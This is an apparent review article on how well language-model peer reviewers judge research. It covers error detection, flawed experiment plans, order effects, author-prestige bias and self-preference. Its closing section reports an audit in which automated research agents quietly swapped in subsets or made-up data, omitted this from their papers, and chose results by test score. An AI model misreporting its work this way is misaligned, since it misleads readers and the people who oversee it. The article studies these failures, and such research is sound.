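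Authors who used Google's tool before submitting to ICML could judge its feedback more directly, by checking their own proofs. Of the 733 who answered the survey by Jayaram and colleagues, 35% said the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Only 65% said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

These surveys are strong evidence that current systems can detect at least some technical errors. Human reviewers are also a low standard for comparison. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which experts missed major errors and recommended accepting the flawed papers.

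### From finding an error to lowering the rating

A review can mention an error without lowering the paper's rating. None of the newer benchmarks measured ratings, and AAAI's system and Google's tool don't produce them. An author benefits from a correct criticism wherever it appears in the review, but an automated research system that selects papers by score benefits only if the criticism lowers the score.

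Planted flaws may not lower the review score enough. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper in Litvak's test, and a reader could easily overlook a fatal error among that many. AAAI's respondents thought that machine reviews gave minor issues too much weight. The Claude models in *PaperAnchor* lowered their scores only modestly, even for papers with no experiments or tables.

Dycke and Gurevych's study is still the best direct test of ratings, but the models they used as reviewers were much weaker than GPT-5.5. Zubeldia and colleagues have released their benchmark, so it would be fairly easy to have GPT-5.5 rate the clean and altered versions of the same papers and see whether the errors it finds lower its scores.

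## What makes a flawed experiment look sound to the strongest models?

Strong models tend to give flawed research a lower score, at least when they judge short experiment plans instead of whole papers. When they don't, they have often noticed the flaw but excused it, for instance because the plan states it openly or because it follows common practice. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) studied these mistakes in *Tampered ML*, using 1,858 pairs of plans. One plan in each pair faithfully describes an experiment from a published machine learning paper, and the other is the same plan with one flaw added.

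### Building and checking the pairs

The plans come from 981 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR selected for talks or spotlights between 2024 and 2026. Language models did most of the construction:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 extracts the setup, data, tuning, metrics and controls of one experiment, marks anything the paper leaves out as unspecified, and turns these facts into a plan of about 1,050 words.
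2. It chooses a methodological flaw and edits it into a copy of the plan. The median edit changes 2% of the text, or about 20 words.
3. Further model calls check that the edit departs from the paper, that it would change the experiment someone ran, that a reader could detect the flaw from the plan alone, and that no odd wording gives it away.
4. Ebadian and colleagues discard the easiest pairs, which a group of models had already judged correctly.

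In about a fifth of the pairs, the flawed plan changes a second factor along with the one under test, so nobody could tell which one caused the result. Other flaws include metrics that don't match the claim, extra tuning for one method, and test data that leaks into training.

Whether an edit damages an experiment is a matter of judgment, so people with graduate-level training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, one person per pair. With the differences highlighted, each person chose the plan they thought was sounder, then learned the planted flaw and judged whether it was real and serious. They accepted 166 pairs (79%). The sample overrepresented pairs that strong models had got wrong, and after correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% confidence interval 81–91%). For most of the rejected pairs, the checkers agreed that the edit had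 changed the method but not that it had clearly made it worse.

### Why the order of the plans matters

Each model received every pair twice, once with the sound plan first and once with it second. It got credit only if it chose the sound plan both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Opus 5 did this on 77.9% of pairs. Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer 7.8% of all pairs in at least one order.

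Even a perfect judge might not reach 100%, because some pairs have no clear answer. If it got the valid 86% right and guessed on the rest, it would score

0.86 + 0.14 × 0.25 ≈ 0.90

By that standard, Opus 5 falls about 12 points short on a benchmark that excludes the easiest pairs. People might not do better. Before they learned the answer, the human checkers picked the sound plan in 59% of pairs. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of human performance, since the pairs were unusually hard and the checkers' main task came after this choice. But even on the 41 pairs that three strong models had all judged correctly in both orders, the checkers picked the sound plan only 66% of the time.

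The older Opus 4.6 shows how much order can matter. It was right in 66% of single readings but right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. If a model is right in both orders on a share *b* of pairs and in exactly one order on a share *x*, its accuracy in single readings is *b* + *x*/2. For Opus 4.6, that gives

*x* = 2 × (0.66 − 0.43) = 0.46

When the order of the two plans was swapped, the model changed its choice in nearly half of the pairs. It picked the wrong plan in both orders in only about 11%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their choice in about 14%.

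Random variation between readings could by itself explain the drop from 66% to 43%, since two independent attempts that each succeed 66% of the time would both succeed 44% of the time. The better evidence for an order effect is that when a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound plan first.

Always choosing the first option would produce that pattern too, so Ebadian and colleagues had Opus 4.7 read the reasoning behind these one-sided successes. In 92% of Opus 4.6's cases, the reasoning identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it was damaging. Opus 4.6 could evidently identify these flaws when it read the sound plan first, yet it chose the flawed plan when that came first.

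Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed plan first distorts how the model judges the sound one. The model may treat the flawed procedure as the norm and the sound plan as a departure from it. Order also affected some models when they chose correctly in either order. The Opus models in particular tended to reason for longer and report less confidence when the sound plan came second.

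### How a sentence can make a flaw attractive

To see why models choose flawed plans, Ebadian and colleagues read the reasoning behind the wrong choices and found seven recurring patterns. They don't report how common each one is. Four have little to do with presentation:

- The model relies on what it remembers, or thinks it remembers, of the published paper instead of reading the plans.
- It criticises both plans but fails to work out which problem matters most.
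- It contradicts itself. In one order, a model called the exclusion of failures from a win rate a red flag, and in the other it praised the same exclusion.
- It applies a real methodological principle in the wrong setting or the wrong direction.

The other three patterns concern how a plan describes and justifies its method. In one, the model treats added detail or disclosure as evidence of rigour. One model acknowledged that the image captions in a flawed plan leaked some information into training, but still preferred that plan because it disclosed the leak, while the sound plan left its procedure unspecified. Disclosure helps readers judge the problem, but it doesn't reduce the leak's effect on the result.

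Models also take common practice as proof of validity. In one case, a model favoured the flawed plan because it followed the usual approach in visual reinforcement learning, where a system learns from images by trial and error. The model marked the sound plan down as less standard. A procedure that has presumably worked for many people can still be wrong for a particular comparison.

In the last pattern, the model repeats the flawed plan's own justification as if it were independent evidence. A single sentence can invite all of these mistakes. Take an invented plan to test whether a new way of choosing training images beats random choice. The sound version contains this sentence:

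- "We tune the learning rate separately for each method on a validation set."

The learning rate controls how much the classifier changes at each step of training, and the best value can differ between methods. Here is the flawed version:

- "Following common practice, we tune the learning rate for the new method over five values on 2,000 validation images, and use the chosen value for the baseline as well so that training conditions are identical."

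The second sentence gives more detail, cites common practice, openly describes what happens to the baseline and offers a reason that sounds fair. But the baseline now has to use a learning rate chosen for the other method. Suppose both methods would reach 71.0% accuracy with their own best learning rates, and the baseline drops to 69.6% with the other method's. The experiment would then show a 1.4-point gain for a method that has no advantage.

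The sentence contains no boosters, so a reviewer that ignored confident tone could still be misled by it. Some experts might also defend using the same settings for every method, since this is sometimes reasonable. Human checkers raised the same kind of objection to many of the pairs they rejected.

*Tampered ML* does not show how much the attractive wording contributes, because it has no versions that state the same flaw in plain words. In the invented plan, the plain version would be "We tune the learning rate for the new method and use that value for the baseline." If models caught the flaw more often in this version, the extra wording would explain the difference. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what drove its choice, and the same arguments may appear just as often when it chooses correctly. Some of the preference for detail may be justified, since a stated procedure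 can be better than an unspecified one.

Hints provide some further evidence that models detect more flaws than they act on. Ebadian and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 896 hard pairs of plans and told them that one plan in each pair contained a deliberate flaw. Both models chose correctly more often, and naming the type of flaw helped further. Separate critiques of each plan, sorted by severity, also helped, even when the prompt didn't mention that anyone had altered a plan. Part of the improvement may be regression toward the mean, because at least one of three models, including these two, had previously failed each pair. Regression wouldn't explain why naming the type of flaw helped more than just announcing one.

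### Choosing between whole proposals

The plans in *Tampered ML* differ by one small edit, which makes the important passage easy to find. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between entire proposals for AI safety research, a less controlled task. Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

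The best model, Fable 5, agreed with that researcher 60% of the time, and the other models ranged down to about 41%. Chance agreement is 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. They took a score for each proposal from someone who had not discussed it with the first researcher, then checked which proposal scored higher. Agreement was 83% when another researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, but there were only 50 such pairs. The models' agreement rates have margins of error of about 10 points.

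In *TASTE*, researchers could discuss and revise their judgments, but the models could not. This difference, which a commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper asked about, probably matters. Across the full dataset, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for strongly confident judgments, and the benchmark's minimum score gap raised it further.

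Here too, swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that changed most tended to agree less with the researchers. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got about a quarter of those 18 right.

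How well a proposal answers a question is part of its content, not its presentation. But like detail and convention, it is easier to check than whether the research would work, and models seem to use it as a substitute for judging that.

Being strong at other tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at this one. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues point out that both were at the frontier on general benchmarks for AI agents. Only Fable 5 scored clearly above chance, and the margin was small. With 92 pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is about 5 points, so even the lowest score, 41%, could be due to chance.

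*TASTE* is weaker evidence about the effect of presentation than *Tampered ML*, because nobody planted a flaw or varied the wording. When a model's judgement differs from the researchers', the difference may reflect a mistake or a different view of which research matters. Researchers disagree about that too. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and traced 23% of disagreements to different expectations about how techniques or future models would behave, and 21% to how people weighed importance, tractability and novelty.

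### From paired plans to full papers

An automated reviewer usually reads one paper, with no sound version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues came closer to this by having models score each plan separately for soundness, from 0 to 100. Each plan received three scores. A model counted as right about a pair if the sound plan had the higher average, and ties counted as half, so chance is again 50%.

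Opus 5 did best, at 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. These results show that planted flaws can lower the ratings strong models give, an effect Dycke and Gurevych could not detect with weaker models and full papers. But the flawed plan scored at least as high as the sound one in 31% or more of Opus 5's pairs. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse than in a single reading of both plans together, and scoring guides written for individual pairs did not close the gap. Scoring plans separately removes the effect of order, but it also keeps the model from comparing them to see where to look.

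Subtle flaws would probably be even harder to catch in full papers. Twenty words are 2% of a typical plan but only 0.25% of an 8,000-word paper, and the surrounding text is full of harmless details, disclosures and references to common practice. The models that scored single plans were also told to judge only soundness and ignore novelty, significance and writing quality, whereas an ordinary review prompt asks about all of these at once.

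A full paper does have one advantage over a plan, since its results can reveal some flaws. Leaked test data may produce suspiciously high accuracy, as in the gesture-recognition paper that Varga gave to six models. The unfair learning rate in the invented plan would not show up in the results this way, because a gain of 1.4 points looks ordinary. Ebadian and colleagues call their accuracies optimistic estimates of how reliable models would be in practice. Their caution is most convincing for flaws like the unfair learning rate, which a reviewer can find only by thinking through the method.

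These mistakes also affect how to interpret the detection rates from full papers. A reviewer might write that the baseline uses the new method's learning rate, add that this is standard and clearly disclosed, and leave its soundness score unchanged. A benchmark that checks only whether the review mentions the right passage could count that as a detection.

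## Do author names, institutions and claims of authority change the verdict?

Author names and institutions allow a cleaner test of a reviewer than framing does, because experimenters can change them without changing the paper's text. The design comes from hiring research, where experimenters send employers similar résumés under different names and count the replies. Those studies need many different résumés because an employer would notice a duplicate. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so experimenters can send it one manuscript thousands of times under randomly assigned names and universities. The author details caused any difference in the average scores.

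Most of these audits find that automated reviewers slightly favour papers from prestigious universities. Famous names and long publication records seem to help more, and the effects of gender are small and inconsistent. None of the audits covers a model released in 2026.

### Ten papers and 402,500 responses

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on ten *PNAS* papers. Three were in biology, three in the social sciences and four in the physical sciences. They invented 40 authors whose names suggest different genders and ethnic groups. They paired each name with Harvard, with Stanford, and with a much less prestigious public university near each (Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus). The model read every combination 50 times under each of five prompts, two of which cast it as an editor and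 three as a specialist reviewer. Each prompt also had 500 anonymous controls.

In the headline result, showing the author's identity lowered the rate at which the reviewer recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about 25% of the 6.7% average. The reviewer recommended rejection in 41 of the 500 anonymous trials, compared with about 33 expected at the rate for named papers. The evidence for this effect is weaker than it looks, because a plain comparison of the two rates gives a *p*-value of 0.22. The regression behind the headline result has a much smaller margin of error, probably because it groups responses by author name and treats all 500 anonymous ones as a single name.

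The reviewer rejected 8.2% of anonymous papers, 6.9% of papers from the less prestigious universities and 6.4% of papers from Harvard and Stanford. If these differences are real, adding any name and university lowered the rejection rate more than changing a less prestigious university to Harvard or Stanford, a pattern that also doesn't fit a simple reward for status.

The comparison between universities is more reliable, with 40,000 responses for each group. The editor's average quality score was 82.5 out of 100 for the prestigious universities and 81.7 for the others, and the reviewer's was 72.4 against 72.0. The editor's penalty for the other universities appeared in all three fields and remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. But it is small, less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale.

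The half-point difference in rejections comes almost entirely from the three biology papers, since prestige hardly changed the rejection rate in the other fields. Fifty readings of a paper give a precise estimate for that paper but don't show how the model would treat others.

Gender made little difference by itself, but its effect depended on the university's prestige. The reviewer rejected women's papers 0.6 percentage points more often than men's at the less prestigious universities and 1.0 points less often at Harvard and Stanford. Only the 1.6-point difference between these two gaps remains statistically significant after correction, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewer favored women at famous universities or penalized women elsewhere.

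Howell and colleagues looked for a cause by having another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, invent 8,000 CVs for the same authors. It gave authors at Harvard and Stanford an average of 39 publications and the others an average of 15. It also labelled 55% of the men and 31% of the women as tenured, compared with national figures of 54% and 41%. Howell and colleagues suggest that similar assumptions about careers explain the lower scores.

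The CVs are weak evidence for that. A different model wrote them, and the prompt stated each person's gender, race and institutional prestige, which made the model more likely to use them. The CVs also showed a large gender gap, while the review scores for men and women differed by at most 0.2 points out of 100. A model's assumptions about careers can evidently have little effect on its paper reviews.

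### Nine models and sixteen institutions

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) used many more papers and models. (Macharla Vasu also led the experiment on confident tone.) The study had nine models review 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted, with one author's name and institution added to the prompt. Eight of the institutions rank highly, such as MIT and Tsinghua, and eight rank lower, such as Savannah State University and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia.

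Most ratings didn't change with the institution. When they did, the stronger institution usually got the higher rating. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. It rated the stronger institution higher in 26% of comparisons and the weaker one higher in 8%. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 15% and 7%. If most of these differences were a single point, the average gap was about 0.2 points for Gemini and 0.1 for GPT-4o-mini. In the tone experiment, which used other models, heavy hedging lowered ratings by about 0.4 points on average.

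Adding any author details changed some decisions, so counting every change would overstate the effect of prestige. QwQ 32B, for example, moved 21% of papers from reject to accept when the author was at a strong institution and 17% when the author was at a weak one, so prestige accounted for about 4 percentage points. Across the four models with published figures, it accounted for 2 to 7 points.

Nationality could explain some of this preference. The authors' names matched the institution's country, and the weaker group includes universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Vietnam, while the stronger group has none there. However, the preference also appears between universities in the same country, where the names were the same. GPT-4o-mini rated 51 papers higher under MIT than under Savannah State, and 13 lower. Between Savannah State and Midlands State University in Zimbabwe, the split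 was only 32 to 24. For this model, prestige seems to matter more than country.

Some reviews mention the institution. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". QwQ called MIT and Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". In another review, QwQ wrote that Savannah State might not be a top institution but that this "shouldn't affect the review". It gave that paper a 7 and the same paper with a Tsinghua affiliation an 8. A single pair like this could be chance, but it shows why an instruction to ignore affiliation may not be enough.

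Other signs of status had larger effects. Macharla Vasu and colleagues described the same author as having either 100 publications at top venues or none. GPT-4o-mini preferred the version with 100 publications for 35% to 52% of papers, depending on the group of papers and the institution, and almost never preferred the version with none. The two Llama models and the smallest Mistral model showed a weaker preference in the same direction. Most models also rated papers by a senior researcher higher than the same papers by an undergraduate. Real manuscripts rarely state publication counts or seniority so directly, so these results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary author line.

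Mistral Small more often favoured women and Gemini tended to favour men, mostly by a few percentage points.

### Preferences behind identical scores

A model can give two versions of a paper the same rating and still lean towards one of them. Before it prints a rating, a language model assigns a probability to each possible number. The printed rating is normally the most probable number, while the expected rating averages all of them:

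expected rating = Σ *r* × *P*(*r*)

where *P*(*r*) is the probability of rating *r*. Suppose that a paper from MIT has a 70% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 7, and that the same paper from Gondar has chances of 80% and 20%. The printed rating is 6 both times, but the expected ratings are 6.3 and 6.2. This matters in practice if the reviewer draws its rating at random from these probabilities, as many systems do, because the MIT version would then get a 7 more often.

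Macharla Vasu and colleagues calculated expected ratings for the seven models whose probabilities they could read. These figures average their results for accepted and rejected papers.

| Reviewer | Printed rating: strong higher / weak higher / tie | Expected rating: strong higher / weak higher / tie | Strong institution's share without ties, printed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 5% / 2% / 93% | 68% / 28% / 4% | 75% / 71% |
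| Mistral Small | 14% / 5% / 81% | 66% / 29% / 5% | 74% / 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% / 1% / 96% | 59% / 27% / 14% | 74% / 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 22% / 10% / 68% | 51% / 30% / 19% | 70% / 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% / 2% / 94% | 53% / 35% / 12% | 61% / 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 32B | 14% / 10% / 76% | 54% / 44% / 3% | 59% / 55% |
| DeepSeek R1 Llama 8B | 14% / 10% / 76% | 53% / 44% / 3% | 58% / 55% |

Ministral's printed ratings look almost neutral, but its expected ratings are clearly higher for papers from strong institutions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training models to behave well may hide such preferences without removing them.

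Rounding is a simpler explanation. A shift of a tenth of a point rarely changes a whole number, so nearly all printed ratings tie. If training had suppressed the preference in the printed ratings, the strong institutions' share of untied comparisons should be higher for the expected ratings than for the printed ones. It is slightly lower for all seven models. The expected ratings show that a preference can exist where most printed scores tie, but the win rate counts a difference of 0.01 the same as a full point, so a rate of 68% doesn't mean the preference is large. Comparing models before and after this kind of training would test directly whether it masks the preference.

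### Famous names

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, tested the effects of famous authors and famous institutions separately. They took 330 economics papers and made 27 versions of each: one anonymous, six with a university, ten with the name of a leading economist and ten with a randomly generated name. Four models rated each version on a six-point scale.

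Papers with random author names scored about the same as anonymous papers. Leading economists' names raised the ratings from every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, or three of the four. GPT-4o-mini added 0.39 points for a leading male economist's name, which is more than the gap between its ratings for papers from the 25 highest-ranked journals in the sample and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. All four models also rated papers from MIT and Harvard higher than anonymous ones.

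The same three models gave leading women less of a boost than leading men. They did not penalize random female names, so the gap may reflect how famous these women are rather than their gender.

People respond to fame too, perhaps more strongly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), who invited 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Among the reviewers, 23% recommended rejection when shown the laureate's name, 48% when shown no name and 65% when shown the junior author's name. No model in these audits changed its verdicts that much, but the effects aren't directly comparable because Huber and colleagues used one unpublished paper, whereas the economics papers had already passed review.

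### A null result from reviewers that barely discriminate

Alharbi, in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of author identity. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large reviewed 165 ICLR 2026 papers with no author details, with prestigious affiliations and with obscure ones. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively, and Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Identity also made no significant difference to how many planted errors the models caught.

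Any effect of prestige would have been hard to detect in these reviewers' scores, because they rated clear rejections and clear acceptances almost the same when they read the text alone. If they shrank the effect of prestige by the same proportion, an effect that moved a human reviewer's score by 0.4 points would move theirs by about 0.02.

The small gaps that appeared, 0.06 points for Qwen and 0.05 for Pixtral, both favour the prestigious institutions. Alharbi reports significance tests for error detection but not for these gaps. A paired test on each paper's scores would show whether they are larger than expected by chance. Llama 3.1 70B's printed ratings tied in 96% of comparisons, but they also tended to favour strong institutions when they differed.

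The obscure institutions were also fictitious. A model may associate a real university with weak research or few resources, but it has no such associations with an invented name. As Alharbi acknowledges, this tests unfamiliarity more than low prestige. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the other audits, although it may be accurate for these two models.

### Authority claimed inside the paper

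Authors can also signal status in the manuscript by mentioning an award, thanking a famous colleague or writing "in our earlier work" before a well-known citation. No published experiment seems to have varied these signals and measured the effect on an automated reviewer's score.

The 100-publication profile is close, but it appeared beside the author's name, not in the paper. An older simulation, *AgentReview* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), is less close. The researchers told simulated reviewers the identities of renowned authors for 10% of papers, and 27.7% of decisions changed, which they attribute to authority bias. But telling one of the simulated reviewers to be responsible also changed about 27% of decisions, and making one knowledgeable changed 32%. Much of the 27.7% could therefore be ordinary variation between runs, and a second run with unchanged settings would show how much.

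Self-citation would be the easiest claim of authority to test, because "in our earlier work" and "in earlier work", followed by the same citation, describe the same research. Awards would be harder to test, because mentioning that a paper builds on a prize-winning method gives the reviewer information about the method as well as the authors. No one has run these experiments yet, so there is almost no evidence either way.

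### What hiding names can and cannot remove

Anonymous review is the obvious remedy, and it is simple to apply to an automated reviewer. A program can delete the author line before passing the paper to the model, which removes the cue that all these audits varied. Howell and colleagues point out that anonymity is easier to enforce with a model than with people, because a model has only the text it is given. This does not hold for a reviewer that can search the web. AAAI's system looks up related work, and a search for a paper's topic could easily return the preprint with its authors' names.

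The manuscript can also reveal who wrote it. Acknowledgements list funders and colleagues, and a reference list full of one person's papers suggests that person is the author. Alharbi deleted both sections to prevent this, but a reviewer can't judge a paper's relation to earlier work without its references. Citing one's own papers in the third person keeps the references, but the list is still full of one person's papers.

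A model's training data can include the work it is asked to review. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of Howell and colleagues' ten papers, although the published versions appeared after its training data ended. That data apparently included preprints, working papers or news coverage. Howell and colleagues then rewrote the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors.

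Language models can sometimes identify who wrote an unfamiliar paper. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) gave models only a title, an abstract and five possible authors, one of them correct. When all five worked on similar topics, Qwen2.5-72B picked the right one 42% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing would. When the other four were unrelated researchers, it was right 69% of the time. The model probably relied on what it had learned about each person's research topics rather than on writing style.

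Gloire and Mitra stress that researchers scored only 11% on the same task. Guessing would average 20%, so this score is a poor benchmark for what human reviewers can do. The task was also easier than real identification, because the right answer was always on the list. When Gloire and Mitra let models name authors freely, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse.

Human reviewers use similar clues to guess who wrote a paper. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) asked reviewers at a software engineering conference what had informed their guesses. They cited the paper's topic 75 times, obvious references to earlier work, data or code 31 times, and an earlier draft 21 times. In *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023), 70% to 86% of anonymous reviews offered no guess, though some of those reviewers may have had one they didn't report.

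Even if a model can name a paper's author when asked, the author's identity may not affect the score it gives. One test would be to remove the names from recognisable papers by famous authors and have the model review each paper both as written and in disguised form, then do the same with papers by unknown authors. If recognition raises scores, disguising the papers should lower the famous authors' scores more.

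## Why are generated papers especially likely to benefit?

If an automated reviewer responds to a paper's prose, generated papers could gain more than human-written ones, even when the authors' names are hidden. There are several possible reasons, some better supported than others.

### Polish no longer separates sound papers from unsound ones

Better research is often better written, partly because good prose used to take effort. In an invented example, people write 1,000 papers, of which 300 are sound, and they polish 70% of the sound papers and 30% of the unsound ones.

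| | Sound | Unsound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 210 | 210 | 50% |
| Unpolished | 90 | 490 | 16% |

Polish, like tone, can be a fair clue to whether a paper is sound. A sound paper is 7/3 times as likely to be polished as an unsound one, so polish raises the odds that a paper is sound from 3/7 to 3/7 × 7/3 = 1. A reviewer could reasonably give a polished paper a 50% chance of being sound.

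If a language model now polishes all 1,000 papers, sound and unsound papers are equally likely to be polished, so the odds stay at 3 to 7 and only 30% of the polished papers are sound. A reviewer who still applies the old rule gives every paper a 50% chance of being sound, and so expects 500 sound papers when there are 300. Most of the gain goes to unsound papers, which make up 490 of the 580 newly polished ones.

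A mixture of human and generated papers is harder to correct for. Suppose an automated system adds 500 polished papers, of which 10% are sound, to the 1,000 human papers in the table. The share of polished papers that are sound is then (210 + 50) / (420 + 500), or 28%. A reviewer that used this figure for every polished paper would still overrate the generated ones, and would now underrate the human ones, half of which are sound.

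Human reviewers' scores suggest that some real generated papers look better than they are. Tang and colleagues had volunteers score the papers from their automated research system, FARS, from 1 to 4 on the same three criteria that ICLR uses. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* gives the corresponding averages for ICLR submissions in 2024 and 2025.

| Papers | Presentation | Soundness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
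| ICLR, human | 2.61 | 2.59 | 2.35 |
| ICLR, machine-assisted | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.04 |
| FARS, generated | 2.46 | 2.15 | 2.00 |

The FARS papers score 0.15 points lower than the human ones in presentation but 0.44 lower in soundness. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers used a rubric adapted to short papers and could inspect each paper's code and logs, which ICLR's reviewers often can't. The machine-assisted papers at ICLR score 0.31 to 0.36 points lower on all three criteria, so machine text did not make those papers look better than their research.

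It is less clear whether automated reviewers apply the old rule. Fancier vocabulary didn't raise scores in the rewriting experiments, so these reviewers don't seem to reward fluent language itself. They do give higher scores to papers that play up their evidence and lower scores to papers that hedge heavily. A model writing a paper can adjust both features whatever the results are, so the argument works for those two. Nobody has measured how much of a generated paper's score comes from them.

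### Writer and reviewer may share tastes

A model may also prefer text written by itself or by similar models. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues showed that language models could recognise and favour their own output on tasks such as summarising news. Wataoka and colleagues then proposed that familiarity was the cause. They measured it with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, and found that model judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did. A model can usually predict its own text easily, so that text would score well, but so would similar text from another model or a person. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) points out that if familiarity is the cause, using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the bias.

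A model's preference for its own papers is easy to confuse with a general preference for fluent text or a correct judgment that the text is better. We can tell them apart by having models A and B each write some papers and then review all of them. If both reviewers rate A's papers half a point higher than B's, the gap reflects a shared preference for A's papers, perhaps because they are better. If reviewer A favours them by 0.7 points and reviewer B by only 0.3, the 0.4-point difference comes from the match between writer and reviewer.

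Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used a larger version of this design for medical questions. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and the same eight models ranked all the answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the measure of self-preference is

average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

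If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the result is 2. Both rankings are of the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was slightly larger when the models' names were hidden (1.24 places) than when they were shown (1.15) on the same questions. The judges also tended to rank longer answers higher. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for which model wrote it.

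This is strong evidence that self-preference exists in 2026 models, but not that style causes it. A model that identifies a certain drug as the right treatment will recommend it when writing an answer and approve of it when judging one. This would matter for papers too, because a model that doesn't recognize a baseline as unfair may use it in an experiment and then pass that experiment in review. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments, so it is also unknown whether the model or the outside judges were right when they disagreed.

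Familiarity explains at most part of the effect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted outputs by how predictable they were to each judge. If familiarity were the whole cause, self-preference should disappear among equally predictable texts, and the study's ratio would be 1. Among the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.03 on health questions but 1.48 on programming tasks. The judges also showed more self-preference for outputs they correctly recognised as their own. A model probably recognises the outputs most typical of it and may favour them for the same features, which would reconcile this result with the small effect of showing names.

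On difficult questions, a judge that can't tell which of two answers is right may also choose its own by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead subtracts a reference judgment of the answer's quality from the judge's score for its own answer. Applying the first method to papers would mean giving a reviewer equally flawed manuscripts from its own model and from another one.

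No one seems to have done this, and the existing results on papers don't suggest a large effect. The only hint of one is that GPT reviewers favoured GPT rewrites more in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues. Rui Li and colleagues tested papers generated by DeepSeek models, but the DeepSeek reviewer favoured them only about half as much as GPT-5.5 did.

A preference seen in rankings may also matter less when a reviewer scores one paper at a time. In the medical experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, presumably because it gives low scores in general. With a fixed acceptance threshold, such a reviewer could reject its own model's papers along with everyone else's.

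### Generated papers can hide their flaws

Automated reviewers usually see only the manuscript, and some of the worst problems in automated research don't appear there. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have appeared in the models' training data.

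Luo and colleagues tested for leakage of test data into training by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would mean something had gone wrong.

Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the data they were given. The AI Scientist v2 used a subset of that data or data it had made up in five of its 20 runs, and four of those runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither substitution in its papers. Papers from The AI Scientist v2 also sometimes omitted the change. A reviewer who read only such a paper would see an excellent result on what looked like the standard test.

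Both systems also reported results selectively. Each runs several experiments and has access to their test scores when it picks the best to pursue or report. To see whether those scores influenced the choice, Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 49% of trials, up from none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

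Choosing a method by its test score inflates the reported result, even when every experiment is run honestly. Suppose five methods are equally accurate and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the five scores will exceed the true accuracy by about 1.2 points on average. If the paper describes only the method with that score, readers can't tell from the text that four others were tested.

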